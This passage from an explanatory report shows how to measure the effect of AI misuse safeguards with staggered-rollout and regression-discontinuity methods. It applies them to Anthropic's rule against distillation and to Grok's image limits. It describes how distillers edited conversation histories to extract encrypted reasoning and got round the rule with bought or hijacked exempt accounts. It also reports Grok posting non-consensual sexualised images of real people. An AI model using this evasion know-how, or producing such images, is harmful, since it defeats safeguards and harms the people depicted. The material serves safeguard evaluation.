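In period 2 the late accounts are still untreated, so they make a clean comparison for the early ones:

(90 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −10

In period 3 the late accounts get the safeguard too, and the only accounts left to compare them with are the early ones, which already have it. The regression includes this comparison as well:

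(90 − 100) − (70 − 90) = +10

Incidents fell by 10 in the late group but by 20 in the early group, where the safeguard's benefit was still growing. The calculation uses the early group's fall as the trend the late group would have followed without the safeguard, so a helpful safeguard appears to have caused 10 extra incidents.

Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille show in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) that in a case this simple, the regression coefficient is the average of the two comparisons. Here that average is zero. But if both groups would have stayed at 100 without the safeguard, it prevented 10 incidents among the early accounts in period 2, 30 in period 3, and 10 among the late accounts, or 50 in all. The coefficient combines those three effects like this:

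1 × (−10) − ½ × (−30) + ½ × (−10) = 0

The largest benefit has a negative weight, so the overall result looks worse when the safeguard works better in the early group's second month. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille find that negative weights are most likely in periods when most groups have the measure and for groups that have had it for a long time. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) adds that they are common when the data contain few periods before the launch, which might be the case for a hurried software release.

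Negative weights do no harm if the effect never changes. If the safeguard had prevented exactly 10 incidents in each of the three bold cells, the same weights would have given −10. A literature survey, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), explains that the regression still gives a sensible average when effects differ between groups, as long as each group's effect stays constant over time. That is a bad assumption for a safeguard, because the people it targets are trying to get around it.

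Andrew Goodman-Bacon extended this arithmetic to any number of groups in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (2021). The regression coefficient is a weighted average of every two-group comparison in the data:

β = Σ wₖ × DiDₖ

Each DiDₖ is an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate, and the weights wₖ are positive and add up to one. Some comparisons set a treated group against units that never get the measure, and some set an early group against a late one that has yet to start. The rest use an early group as the control for a late one. *What Do We Get from Two-Way Fixed Effects Regressions?* (2021) explains that these compare the periods when both groups have the measure with the periods when only the early group has it. Larger groups get more weight, and so do groups that start near the middle of the period the data cover. An individual effect can still have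 a negative weight, because the early group's results are subtracted when it serves as the control.

*Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) applies the decomposition to minimum wage increases in US states. Comparisons with untreated states had about 57% of the weight and an average estimate of +0.006. Comparisons with already-treated states had about 20% and averaged −0.006. The remaining comparisons averaged +0.001, so the pooled estimate is about +0.0025, less than half the average from comparisons with untreated states. The paper does not treat the whole gap as bias, because the comparisons cover different states and lengths of time.

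The share of weight on comparisons that use already-treated units as controls is a warning sign of bias, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias. In one version of a well-known dataset on US divorce laws, these comparisons have 6% of the weight, yet none of the individual effects has a negative weight. Free software for Stata and R calculates the shares, so they are easy to check.

### Effects by group and period

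Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's solution, in *Difference-in-Differences with multiple time periods* (2021), is to estimate a separate effect for each group in each period and never use a treated unit as a control. Let G be the period in which a unit starts. Let Yₜ(g) be its outcome in period t if it starts in period g, and Yₜ(∞) its outcome if it never starts. The effect in period t on the group that started in period g is then:

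ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(∞) | G = g]

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". To estimate it, the analyst compares the group's average outcome, Ȳ, with that of a control group C, made up of units that have not started by period t:

ATT(g, t) = (Ȳ for group g in period t − Ȳ for group g in period g − 1) − (Ȳ for C in period t − Ȳ for C in period g − 1)

Period g − 1 is the last period before the group starts. This is the same two-by-two formula with an added rule about who can be in the control group. It still works only if parallel trends hold and users don't change their behaviour before the launch.

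In the example above, the formula gives an effect of −10 for the early accounts in period 2 and no estimate for period 3, because every account has the safeguard by then. The regression could use period 3 only by assuming that the safeguard's effect was constant. A company that wants to know how well a safeguard works in its third month therefore has to leave some accounts without it for three months.

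With 47 start dates and 72 months, a full table of group-time effects is too large to read and each entry is too noisy to trust, so researchers average them. They can average over all groups and periods, weighted by the number of units, as in the Chicago table. To see how an effect develops, they can average across groups at the same distance from their start:

θ(ℓ) = Σ N_g × ATT(g, g + ℓ) / Σ N_g

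Here ℓ is the number of periods since the start, N_g is the number of units in group g, and the sums cover every group observed for that long. A graph of θ(ℓ) against ℓ is called an event-study plot.

The choice of control group also affects precision. When every unit eventually gets the measure, a related method by Sun and Abraham uses only the last group to start as the control. In Chicago, less than 1% of the officers started in the final month. In Roth and Sant'Anna's simulations of that rollout, Sun and Abraham's estimates varied two to four times as much as Callaway and Sant'Anna's, which use everyone still waiting as the control. A company that plans to treat all of its accounts should make the last wave large.

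### What a real lottery adds

Parallel trends allows the groups to differ from the start. A lottery does better, because it makes them alike on average in every period before the launch. Roth and Sant'Anna use this extra information to get more precise estimates. With two groups and two periods, their estimator is:

effect = (difference after the launch) − β × (difference before the launch)

Setting β to 1 gives difference-in-differences, and setting it to 0 compares the two groups only after the launch. If a lottery set the order, any difference before the launch is due to chance and averages out to zero, so every fixed value of β gives an unbiased estimate. The analyst can therefore use the data to find the value of β that makes the estimate least noisy.

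The best value depends on how well a unit's past predicts its future. If an account flagged in March is hardly more likely than any other to be flagged in April, subtracting the March difference mostly adds noise. In a simulation with no correlation between periods and 1,000 units per group, difference-in-differences estimates varied 1.45 times as much as those of the efficient estimator. With a correlation of 0.99, difference-in-differences did as well as the efficient estimator, while estimates from the plain comparison varied seven times as much.

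In Chicago, the new method narrowed the confidence intervals by a factor of 1.4 to 8.4. The older method could rule out only reductions in complaints of more than 33%, while the new one ruled out reductions of more than 13%. In simulations of the Chicago rollout, the largest gain in precision over Callaway and Sant'Anna's method was about the same as having 3.4 times as many officers would give.

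The new estimates are more precise, but if the training order isn't random, they can be biased even when parallel trends holds and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method still works. Because some Chicago officers may have volunteered early, the estimates in the right-hand column of the table deserve a little less confidence than their narrow intervals suggest.

A lottery also makes it simple to test whether chance could explain the result. The analyst divides the estimated effect by its standard error. A computer then shuffles the real start dates among the units, keeping the group sizes the same, and repeats the calculation many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Roth and Sant'Anna used 500 shuffles. For use of force in Chicago, the p-value ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, depending on how they averaged the effects and which estimator they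 used.

If the measure affected nobody, this test is accurate even in small samples, without assumptions about how outcomes are distributed. In large samples it also works for the weaker hypothesis that the average effect is zero, where the measure may have helped some units and harmed others. The test suits data on AI misuse because a handful of accounts can produce most of the incidents, and standard formulas work poorly on such lopsided data. But the shuffle has to follow the same rules as the real lottery. If the company put linked accounts into the same wave, the analyst must shuffle them as a group.

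### Trends before the launch

Without a lottery, analysts usually check the pre-launch part of the event-study plot. The safeguard cannot have caused differences in that period unless users anticipated it, so a flat line near zero is some evidence for parallel trends. Chicago's plots showed no significant differences before training and no clear effect afterwards for any of the three outcomes.

Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* (2022) warns against relying on this check. A test can fail to find a difference in trends because there is none, or because the data are too noisy. Suppose that misuse in the first wave was already falling by 2 incidents a month relative to the other accounts, and that the standard error of the monthly difference is also 2. A standard test on one month's change would miss this difference in trends about five times in six. If the trend continued for three months after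 the launch, the analysis would wrongly credit the safeguard with preventing 6 incidents.

Going ahead only when the test finds no trend can make the bias worse. A downward trend is easiest to miss when the first wave happens to have unusually high misuse in the month before launch, because the temporary rise masks the decline. That month is also the baseline for measuring the effect, so when misuse returns to its usual level, the drop looks like a further effect of the safeguard.

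In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023), Ashesh Rambachan and Roth replace the pass-or-fail test with a range of possible effects. The analyst finds the largest gap that opened between the groups' trends from one period to the next before the launch, then decides how many times as large the gaps afterwards could plausibly be. Suppose the estimated effect in the first month is −12 flagged accounts per 10,000, and the largest earlier gap was 2. If the gap after the launch was no larger, the true effect lies between −14 and −10, and if it could be twice as large, between −16 and −8. The range reaches zero only if the gap could be six times as large.

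These ranges leave out sampling error, which the full method adds. They also widen with time because the gaps can accumulate, so a limit of 2 a month allows a total error of 6 in either direction by the third month. In another version of the method, the analyst extends the earlier difference in trends as a straight line and limits how sharply it could bend. If the first wave was already improving by 2 a month relative to the others and the line doesn't bend at all, the estimate of −12 becomes −10.

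The analyst still has to choose the limit, and past data may be a poor guide to it. A jailbreak that spreads among users of one product but not another could open a larger gap than any in the earlier data. Even so, a company that publishes the range gives its critics much more to work with than one that says only that trends "looked parallel", because they can argue about whether, for example, a gap six times the previous record is plausible.

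### A safeguard that wears off

In the earlier example the safeguard became more effective over time, and the regression hid its benefit. Safeguards against misuse may well do the opposite, as offenders learn which wordings still get through. Suppose the safeguard prevents 30 incidents in its first month and only 10 in its second:

| Accounts | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
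| Early | 100 | **70** | **90** |
| Late | 100 | 100 | **70** |

The clean comparison in period 2 gives −30. The comparison of late with already-treated early accounts gives (70 − 100) − (90 − 70) = −50, because it assumes that the late group would have risen as much as the early group rebounded if it had not received the safeguard. The regression averages the two and gives −40, which is larger than the safeguard's effect in any group in any month. The true average over the three bold cells is about −23.

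*Regression Not-to-the-Mean*, a 2026 paper that uses overdose deaths as its illustration, explains that in staggered rollouts generally, the regression can give too much weight to short-term effects and negative weight to long-term ones. This error is convenient for a company that wants to report success, and outsiders should be suspicious of a single regression coefficient for any safeguard that people have a reason to evade.

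It is better to estimate group-time effects, use only accounts still waiting for the mitigation as controls, and report the results by time since launch. If a hash set the rollout order and the company kept to it, Roth and Sant'Anna's estimator will give the narrowest intervals, and the company can test the result by shuffling the wave assignments. If engineers chose the order for convenience, Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator with Rambachan and Roth's ranges is safer because it doesn't assume the order was random, though the intervals will be wider.

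Averages by time since launch can still hide how offenders are adapting. The next table shows invented effects in periods 1, 2 and 3 for three equal waves that start one period apart. A fourth group does not get the safeguard in any of these periods.

| Wave | Each offender learns separately | A bypass spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| First | −30, −20, −10 | −30, −20, −10 |
| Second | not started, −30, −20 | not started, −20, −10 |
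| Third | not started, not started, −30 | not started, not started, −10 |

The first wave looks the same whether offenders learn separately or someone has posted a bypass online, so a company that studied only that wave could not tell which had happened. If offenders learn separately, the safeguard still works at full strength on people who haven't encountered it before. If someone has posted a bypass, the safeguard is already weak when a new wave gets it, and the company needs to fix the safeguard. In that case, the averages by time since launch would be −20, −15 and −10, and the decline would look half as steep as it was in the first wave. The analyst should therefore also compare waves within the same calendar period.

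With Lyu and Wang's estimators, the analyst can let the effect vary with time since the start, with calendar time, with both or with neither. Their method also reduces noise by using machine learning to predict each unit's outcome from its earlier characteristics, though they recommend simpler models for small samples. For a safeguard, the natural choice is to let the effect vary with both time since the start and calendar time, because nobody knows in advance how a bypass will spread. But this requires estimating many more effects, so each wave must include a lot of accounts.

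All of these methods have no controls left once the last wave gets the safeguard. In *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026) developed a way to keep estimating the effect after that point. They combine a trial whose control group has since received the treatment with an outside group that never did, such as patients in medical records or users in a platform's historical logs. Their method allows for some hidden differences between the two groups but assumes people with the same observed and hidden characteristics would have followed the same trend in both.

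Old logs are unlikely to meet that condition for misuse, because the people in them were using weaker models and different jailbreaks. If it is acceptable to leave some accounts unprotected, a small, randomly chosen group that gets the mitigation later would give a more reliable answer. The company should choose the length of the delay before launch, based on the decision it has to make. If it must decide in week 12 whether a classifier is still worth the legitimate requests it blocks, it needs an estimate for week 12. An average since launch would mostly reflect the weeks before offenders had adapted.

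## Claude's preserved thinking, applied first to new accounts

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5.1 model with a safeguard it calls preserved thinking. The safeguard is meant to hinder illicit distillation, the unauthorised training of a rival model on Claude's outputs. It imposed a new rule only on accounts created on or after 31 August. This exact cutoff gives researchers a comparison that most staged launches lack. However, distillers often control thousands of accounts, some of which may be exempt.

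### The rule and the accounts it covers

The rule applies to Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude may reason through a problem before it answers, and the API returns this reasoning to the customer in an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software sends the block back with the next message so that Claude has the full conversation. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that nothing before the block has changed since Claude produced it. If something has, the API returns an error or, if the customer prefers, removes the block and answers without it. Distillers had been editing earlier parts of conversations to extract reasoning that the encryption was supposed to protect.

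Honest developers also edit conversations, most often to shorten long ones. The rule may break their software until they rewrite it, so Anthropic had a practical reason to exempt existing customers at first.

The table combines the help page's list of affected accounts with the launch dates in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 (00:00 UTC) | Older accounts |
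|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Rule applies | Exempt |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Rule applies | Exempt |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Rule applies | Exempt |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Rule applies | Exempt |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Rule applies | Rule applies |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Rule applies | Rule applies |

Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the help page, adds that models older than Fable 5.1 do not run this check for anyone.

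An "account" here can be an organisation on Anthropic's own platform, an account on Amazon Bedrock, or a project on Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, so one customer can have several. A bank that has used Claude for two years and opens another Google Cloud project in September has one exempt account and one covered by the rule. An analyst who wants to study new customers would therefore need to know who owns each account as well as when it was created.

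### Why old accounts are a poor comparison group

Anthropic says it started with new accounts because that is where it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. This is a good reason to apply the rule to them first, but it means new and old accounts had different rates of misuse before the rule existed. The rule may therefore have worked even if new accounts are still used to extract more reasoning than old ones. If they are used to extract less, some of the gap could come from other differences between new and old accounts.

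At least Anthropic selected accounts by creation date rather than behaviour, so there is no reason to expect regression to the mean in the covered accounts. OpenAI, in contrast, selects on behaviour when it restricts organisations that repeatedly send risky requests.

Ordinary difference-in-differences fails here because it needs data on both groups from before the rule applied. The covered accounts did not exist before 31 August, and Fable 5.1 had the rule from its first day. When Opus 5.5 launched on 22 September, the oldest covered accounts were three weeks old, but the rule had already applied to them whenever they used Fable 5.1.

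One could instead compare models rather than periods. Opus 5, an earlier model, does not run the check, so the gap between new and old accounts on Opus 5 could stand in for the gap Fable 5.1 would have had without the rule. The numbers below are invented and are given as attempts to extract reasoning per 1,000 accounts in one month.

| Model | New accounts | Old accounts | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
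| Opus 5 (no rule) | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 (rule for new accounts) | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The estimated effect is 20 − 40 = −20 attempts per 1,000 new accounts. But suppose that 10 of the 60 attempts on Opus 5 came from people who had moved there because of the rule. Without the rule, new accounts would have made 50 attempts on Opus 5, a gap of 30. The same gap on Fable 5.1 would have meant 60 attempts there. The rule would then have moved 10 attempts from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 and prevented none, although the formula gives a reduction of 20.

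The method also assumes that distillers with new accounts don't especially prefer the newest model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign it attributes to the Chinese company MiniMax, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Comparing accounts on either side of the cutoff

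Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of a rule with a cutoff by comparing cases just above and just below it. If a university gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 80 on an exam, students who scored 79 and 80 are probably much alike, unlike students who scored 30 and 80. A sudden difference in later results between students just below and just above the cutoff is therefore evidence of the scholarship's effect.

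For preserved thinking, the score is the time when an account was created. Let X be that time, measured from midnight UTC at the start of 31 August, so that X is negative for exempt accounts and zero or positive for covered ones. Let Y be the number of extraction attempts from the account. The estimate is the jump in average attempts at the cutoff:

τ = lim(x → 0⁺) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x → 0⁻) E[Y | X = x]

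The first term is the average that covered accounts approach as their creation times get closer to the cutoff, and the second is the same for exempt accounts. In practice, the analyst takes accounts from a window around the cutoff and fits a line on each side:

Yᵢ = a + τDᵢ + b₁Xᵢ + b₂DᵢXᵢ + eᵢ

D is 1 for covered accounts and 0 for exempt ones. The b terms let misuse rise or fall with the creation date, with a different slope on each side of the cutoff, and e is the remaining noise.

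This can reverse the result of a simple comparison. Suppose old accounts average 20 misuse attempts per 1,000 and new ones average 30, which makes the rule look harmful. But among the old accounts, the newer ones have higher rates, reaching 40 for those created just before the cutoff. Accounts created just after it average 28, so the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 12 per 1,000, or 30%.

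The method requires that average misuse without the rule change smoothly with the creation date, with no jump at the cutoff, but it does not require parallel trends. Even if that holds, the estimate applies only to accounts created around the end of August, and the effect on long-established accounts could be quite different.

The comparison should be between accounts of the same age, because a fraudulent account may behave differently in its first week than in its tenth. But if the window of creation dates is wide, accounts reach the same age on different dates, when different models may be available. An account created on 3 August was two weeks old on 17 August, before Fable 5.1 came out. An account created on 28 September was two weeks old on 12 October, when its owner could choose among four models with the rule. A narrow window avoids this problem but leaves fewer accounts to compare.

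### The days around 31 August

A cutoff is most useful when nobody can choose which side to be on. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* first mention the rule on 1 September, a day after the cutoff. A copy from early September already has the entry, so Anthropic did not add it months later. Backdating the cutoff helped the comparison because people who learned of the rule from the notes were too late to open an exempt account. Partners and early testers may have known sooner.

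Hourly sign-up counts would show whether many people opened accounts just before the midnight UTC cutoff. If sign-ups bunched then, someone probably had advance notice, especially if those accounts shared payment details or were later used to send similar requests. A smooth count would be reassuring but not conclusive, because one distiller could open 50 accounts without visibly raising it.

Sign-ups could also have jumped for reasons unrelated to the rule. The cutoff fell at midnight UTC at the start of Monday 31 August, so accounts created just before it were weekend sign-ups, and those created just after it included the first of the working week. It was 5 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco and 8 a.m. on Monday in Beijing. Hobbyists, companies and distillers may sign up at different times of the week, so the mix of customers could have changed at the cutoff even without the rule.

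The launch of Fable 5.1 a day later is a bigger problem. Anyone who signed up from 1 September onwards may have come for the new model, and distillers want new models. Only the accounts opened on 31 August are both covered and older than the launch.

The best available comparison may be between accounts created on Monday 24 August and those created on Monday 31 August, each in their third week. That week ran from 7 to 13 September for the older accounts and from 14 to 20 September for the newer ones. Fable 5.1 was available throughout both weeks, and both ended before Opus 5.5 launched and before 24 September, when Anthropic changed how it charges for blocked requests. The analyst could repeat the comparison for earlier pairs of Mondays, using a model without the rule, to see how much accounts created a week apart normally differ.

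Even this comparison would miss a common kind of offender, the distiller who opens an account and uses it the same day. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. A same-day distiller could have used Fable 5.1 only from 1 September, and so only from a covered account, which leaves no exempt accounts of this kind for comparison. The Monday comparison would cover accounts that people kept for two weeks before using them, or that went undetected for that long. The analyst should also keep banned accounts in the denominator, since excluding them would remove the worst offenders from both groups.

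### Who opted in and who could get an old account

According to the developer guide, owners of exempt accounts can ask the API to enforce the rule on individual requests. A software company might do this to test whether its product will work for customers with newer accounts, but a distiller has no reason to. If an analyst moved these volunteers into the covered group, that group would gain unusually honest users and the rule would look more effective than it was. Analysts can avoid this by grouping accounts by creation date, whatever their owners chose later. The volunteers then make the two groups slightly more alike in treatment, but they probably made few extraction attempts.

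Developers with accounts created after the cutoff cannot opt out. If a thinking block's history has changed, they can choose to get an error or have the block removed, but either way, Claude does not receive the block.

A distiller can get around the rule by using an exempt account, because an account keeps its creation date when someone else takes control of it. The distiller might buy an old account, take one over, or pay for access to one. In the February report, Anthropic described commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. A service that held accounts from before 31 August could offer its customers exempt access afterwards. Anthropic could check for this by counting the old accounts that became active again in September after months of silence, or that suddenly changed their payment details and their pattern of requests.

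### How switching makes the rule look better

Suppose two equal groups of accounts, one new and one old, would each make 100 extraction attempts without the rule. With the rule, the new accounts make 40 attempts and the old ones make 130. An analyst who used the old accounts as the counterfactual would report a reduction of 90 attempts, or 69%. But the total has fallen only from 200 to 170, or 15%.

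The rule removed 60 attempts from the new accounts, and half of those moved to the old ones. Each attempt that moved counts twice in the gap, because it lowers the figure for the new accounts and raises the figure for the old ones. If the rule removes R attempts from the new accounts and a share s of them moves to old accounts, the results are:

gap = R(1 + s)

attempts prevented = R(1 − s)

With R = 60, different amounts of switching give these results:

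| Share that moves | New accounts | Old accounts | Gap | Total | Fall in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40 | 100 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| A quarter | 40 | 115 | 75 | 155 | 22.5% |
| Half | 40 | 130 | 90 | 170 | 15% |
| All | 40 | 160 | 120 | 200 | 0% |

The gap is widest when every distiller escapes the rule, so a company that reported only the gap would rate its safeguard most highly when it prevented nothing.

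Regression discontinuity reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The attempts that move may spread across accounts of every age, and only a few of those accounts date from late August. If accounts created just before the cutoff would have made 100 attempts without the rule and gain only 1 of the 30 that moved, the gap at the cutoff is 61. That is close to the 60 attempts that left the new accounts, but about twice the 30 that the rule prevented. To estimate the number prevented, the analyst needs to know what the total across all accounts would have been without the rule, and there is no untreated group from which to estimate that total.

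The February report suggests that a large share of attempts could move to other accounts. Anthropic attributed three campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. An operator like this can respond to a new rule by sending more of its traffic through the accounts that still work, without opening or buying new ones.

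These networks also make the effective sample much smaller than the number of accounts suggests. MiniMax's campaign alone produced more than 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total. If one operator moves its traffic, thousands of accounts change together, and a standard error calculated as if they were independent will be far too small. The analyst should treat each network as one unit, which may leave only a handful of units responsible for most of the misuse.

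Comparing networks might also work better than comparing individual accounts. Some networks presumably had many accounts from before 31 August and others had few. If switching is common, extraction should fall more in networks with few old accounts. The two kinds of network could differ in other ways, such as skill and experience, so comparing their activity before September would help.

### The extension in November

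On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which apply the rule to every account. This resembles the second wave of a staggered rollout, except that old accounts get the safeguard only if their owners change models. An old account that stays on Fable 5.1 is still exempt, so a distiller could choose between a better model and one that is easier to distil. Mythos 5.2 is of little use for studying misuse, because Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified.

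Several other things changed for customers who moved from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. The price per million tokens (word fragments) fell from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output. Thinking blocks from the new model work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison of old accounts would attribute the effects of these changes to the rule.

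New accounts can help here, because those that moved to Fable 5.2 got the same model, price and restriction on sharing, but were already under the rule. Suppose extraction attempts per 1,000 accounts fell from 30 to 18 among old accounts that moved and from 28 to 24 among new ones. The difference-in-differences formula gives:

(18 − 30) − (24 − 28) = −8

But if the rule's effect was fading among the new accounts, and their figure would otherwise have dropped to 22, the estimate should have been −6. This is the usual risk of using already-treated accounts as controls. The calculation also covers only owners who chose to move, so it would exclude distillers who stayed on Fable 5.1 because it still suited them.

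The extension is more useful as a check on the cutoff analysis. On Fable 5.2, accounts created on 30 and 31 August are under the same rule, so there should be no jump between them. A jump of the same size as on Fable 5.1 would probably be due to a difference in who signed up on those days. If the jump appears only on Fable 5.1, that explanation is much weaker. However, the accounts were already ten weeks old when Fable 5.2 came out, and Anthropic would have banned many of the distillers among them by then.

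### The claimed fall of 90 to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the same result as a number of extracted reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The range is wider than the percentages make it seem, since distillers who used to extract 1,000 tokens would now get between 10 and 100.

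Radar Digital reports that the figure comes from Anthropic's own estimates of the reasoning extracted on its platform. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to bypass all of the new protections together and did not know how long the results would last. Neither Radar Digital nor *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the post, mentions a comparison group or gives the dates of the "before" period.

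Those dates matter because a few campaigns account for much of the activity. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, more than the total for the three campaigns it had described in February. If the baseline included a campaign of that size and the later period did not, extraction could have fallen sharply without any new safeguard. Distillers could also have become harder to identify, in which case part of the apparent fall would be extraction that Anthropic did not detect.

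The figure also measures the loss of one kind of data, not the loss to a rival developer. According to 许, Anthropic found that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Full reasoning clearly helped, but distillers who lost it could still get much of the benefit from what remained.

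Preserved thinking was only one of the methods behind the claimed fall. The next table lists the main changes that Anthropic and the two summaries describe.

| Change | When | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against edited histories, starting with Fable 5.1 | From 1 September | Created from 31 August |
| Earlier models cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning | 1 September | All |
| Charges for some requests blocked before any output | 24 September | All |
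| Sonnet 5.5's reasoning works only in the original account or a linked one | 28 September | All |
| Two-stage classifiers that block extraction attempts | In use by 12 October | All users of several models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5 |
| Tighter usage limits and bans | Continuing | Accounts linked to extraction attempts |

The charges apply to three categories of blocked requests, including attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says it is resuming billing in categories where it measures few false alarms. Charges could discourage people from trying again. But classifiers and bans could also lower the total amount of extracted reasoning, so researchers can't tell from the total how much each measure contributed.

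The rule alone could have produced a 90% fall only under demanding conditions, because on 12 October it did not yet cover any old account by default. Without switching, at least 90% of the extraction that would otherwise have happened would have had to come from accounts created since 31 August, almost all of it through models with the rule. This is possible, because if Anthropic was banning distillers' accounts within hours, most of the accounts distillers were using in October may have been new.

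In that case, the bans and the rule would have reinforced each other. Before 31 August, a banned distiller could open an equally useful replacement account. Afterwards, every replacement was subject to the rule, so each ban reduced the limited stock of exempt accounts. A creation-date cutoff may therefore have been a good choice for enforcement, even though it makes the effects harder to separate. There may be no single correct way to divide the fall between the rule and the bans, since each could have done much less without the other.

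To separate the effects of the measures as far as possible, Anthropic would need daily counts of attempts and extracted tokens, broken down by model, account creation date and network. It would also need the date of every ban and classifier change. The jump at the cutoff would help isolate the effect of the rule, because the charges and classifiers did not depend on account age. A sudden change in attempts on 24 September among both old and new accounts would suggest that the charges caused it. Anthropic could measure how much the rule and the classifiers overlap by running the classifiers on requests that the rule had rejected and counting how many they would have blocked.

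The counts should come from a detector that stayed the same throughout, and one candidate is the check itself. Since 14 September, developers with exempt accounts have been able to ask the API to report edited histories without enforcing the rule, so Anthropic can apply the same test to old and new accounts. But many edits are innocent, and developers with new accounts will fix their software after the first few errors. Failed checks would then fall even if no distiller had changed behaviour, so Anthropic would still have to identify which edits were extraction attempts.

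The simplest useful figure would be the fall in extracted reasoning among old accounts alone, up to 12 October. The rule did not cover these accounts, and distillers switching to them would have increased extraction. If extraction from old accounts also fell by 90% or more, the bans, classifiers and other measures, or the end of a large campaign, would be a better explanation than the rule. If it stayed level or rose while extraction from new accounts collapsed, the rule would be a more likely explanation, and the size of any rise would give Anthropic a first estimate of how many distillers had switched accounts.

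## Grok's image limits, applied by payment, product and country

In January 2026 the social network X restricted the image tools of Grok, the chatbot made by its owner xAI, during a scandal over their misuse. Users had been turning photos of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images without their consent, and Grok had publicly posted millions of these images. The limits took effect over about a week and applied to only some users, products and countries. Nearly all the published figures come from outsiders, who counted what they could see on X.

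### A week of restrictions

Anyone on X can mention Grok's public account under someone else's photo and ask for a change, and Grok posts the edited picture in the same thread. Virginia alleges that X opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The Independent dates the photo-editing feature to 29 December. According to a New York Times analysis, interest surged two days later, when Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

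| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can make or edit images through the public Grok account | Another editing tool on X; Grok's own app and website |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | Other countries |
| 14 January (announced) | The Grok account no longer edits real people into revealing clothing, for any user | Grok's own app and website |
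| 14 January (announced) | Grok on X no longer generates images of real people in bikinis or underwear where that is illegal | Places where it is legal |

Conger and colleagues date the payment limit to 8 January, possibly because of time zones. X's statement of 14 January, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), covers the last two rows. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the Associated Press found on 15 January that free users could still edit images elsewhere on X and on the standalone app and website. The app and website were also more permissive to begin with, as xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content there in August 2025.

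### Six measurements that do not make a trend

The first large sample came from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted for about 8,500 users and used a Google vision model to classify whether each showed a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar shares. The label doesn't record consent, so it would include a picture that a woman had requested of herself. AI Forensics' follow-up policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), repeats the measurement for two days in mid-January but doesn't say how many images it used.

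At the peak, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted men and children as well as women, and it treated any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. 12,995 of the images met that definition, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who monitored the account for 24 hours, found the highest share. Her results appear in Nolan (2026), *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

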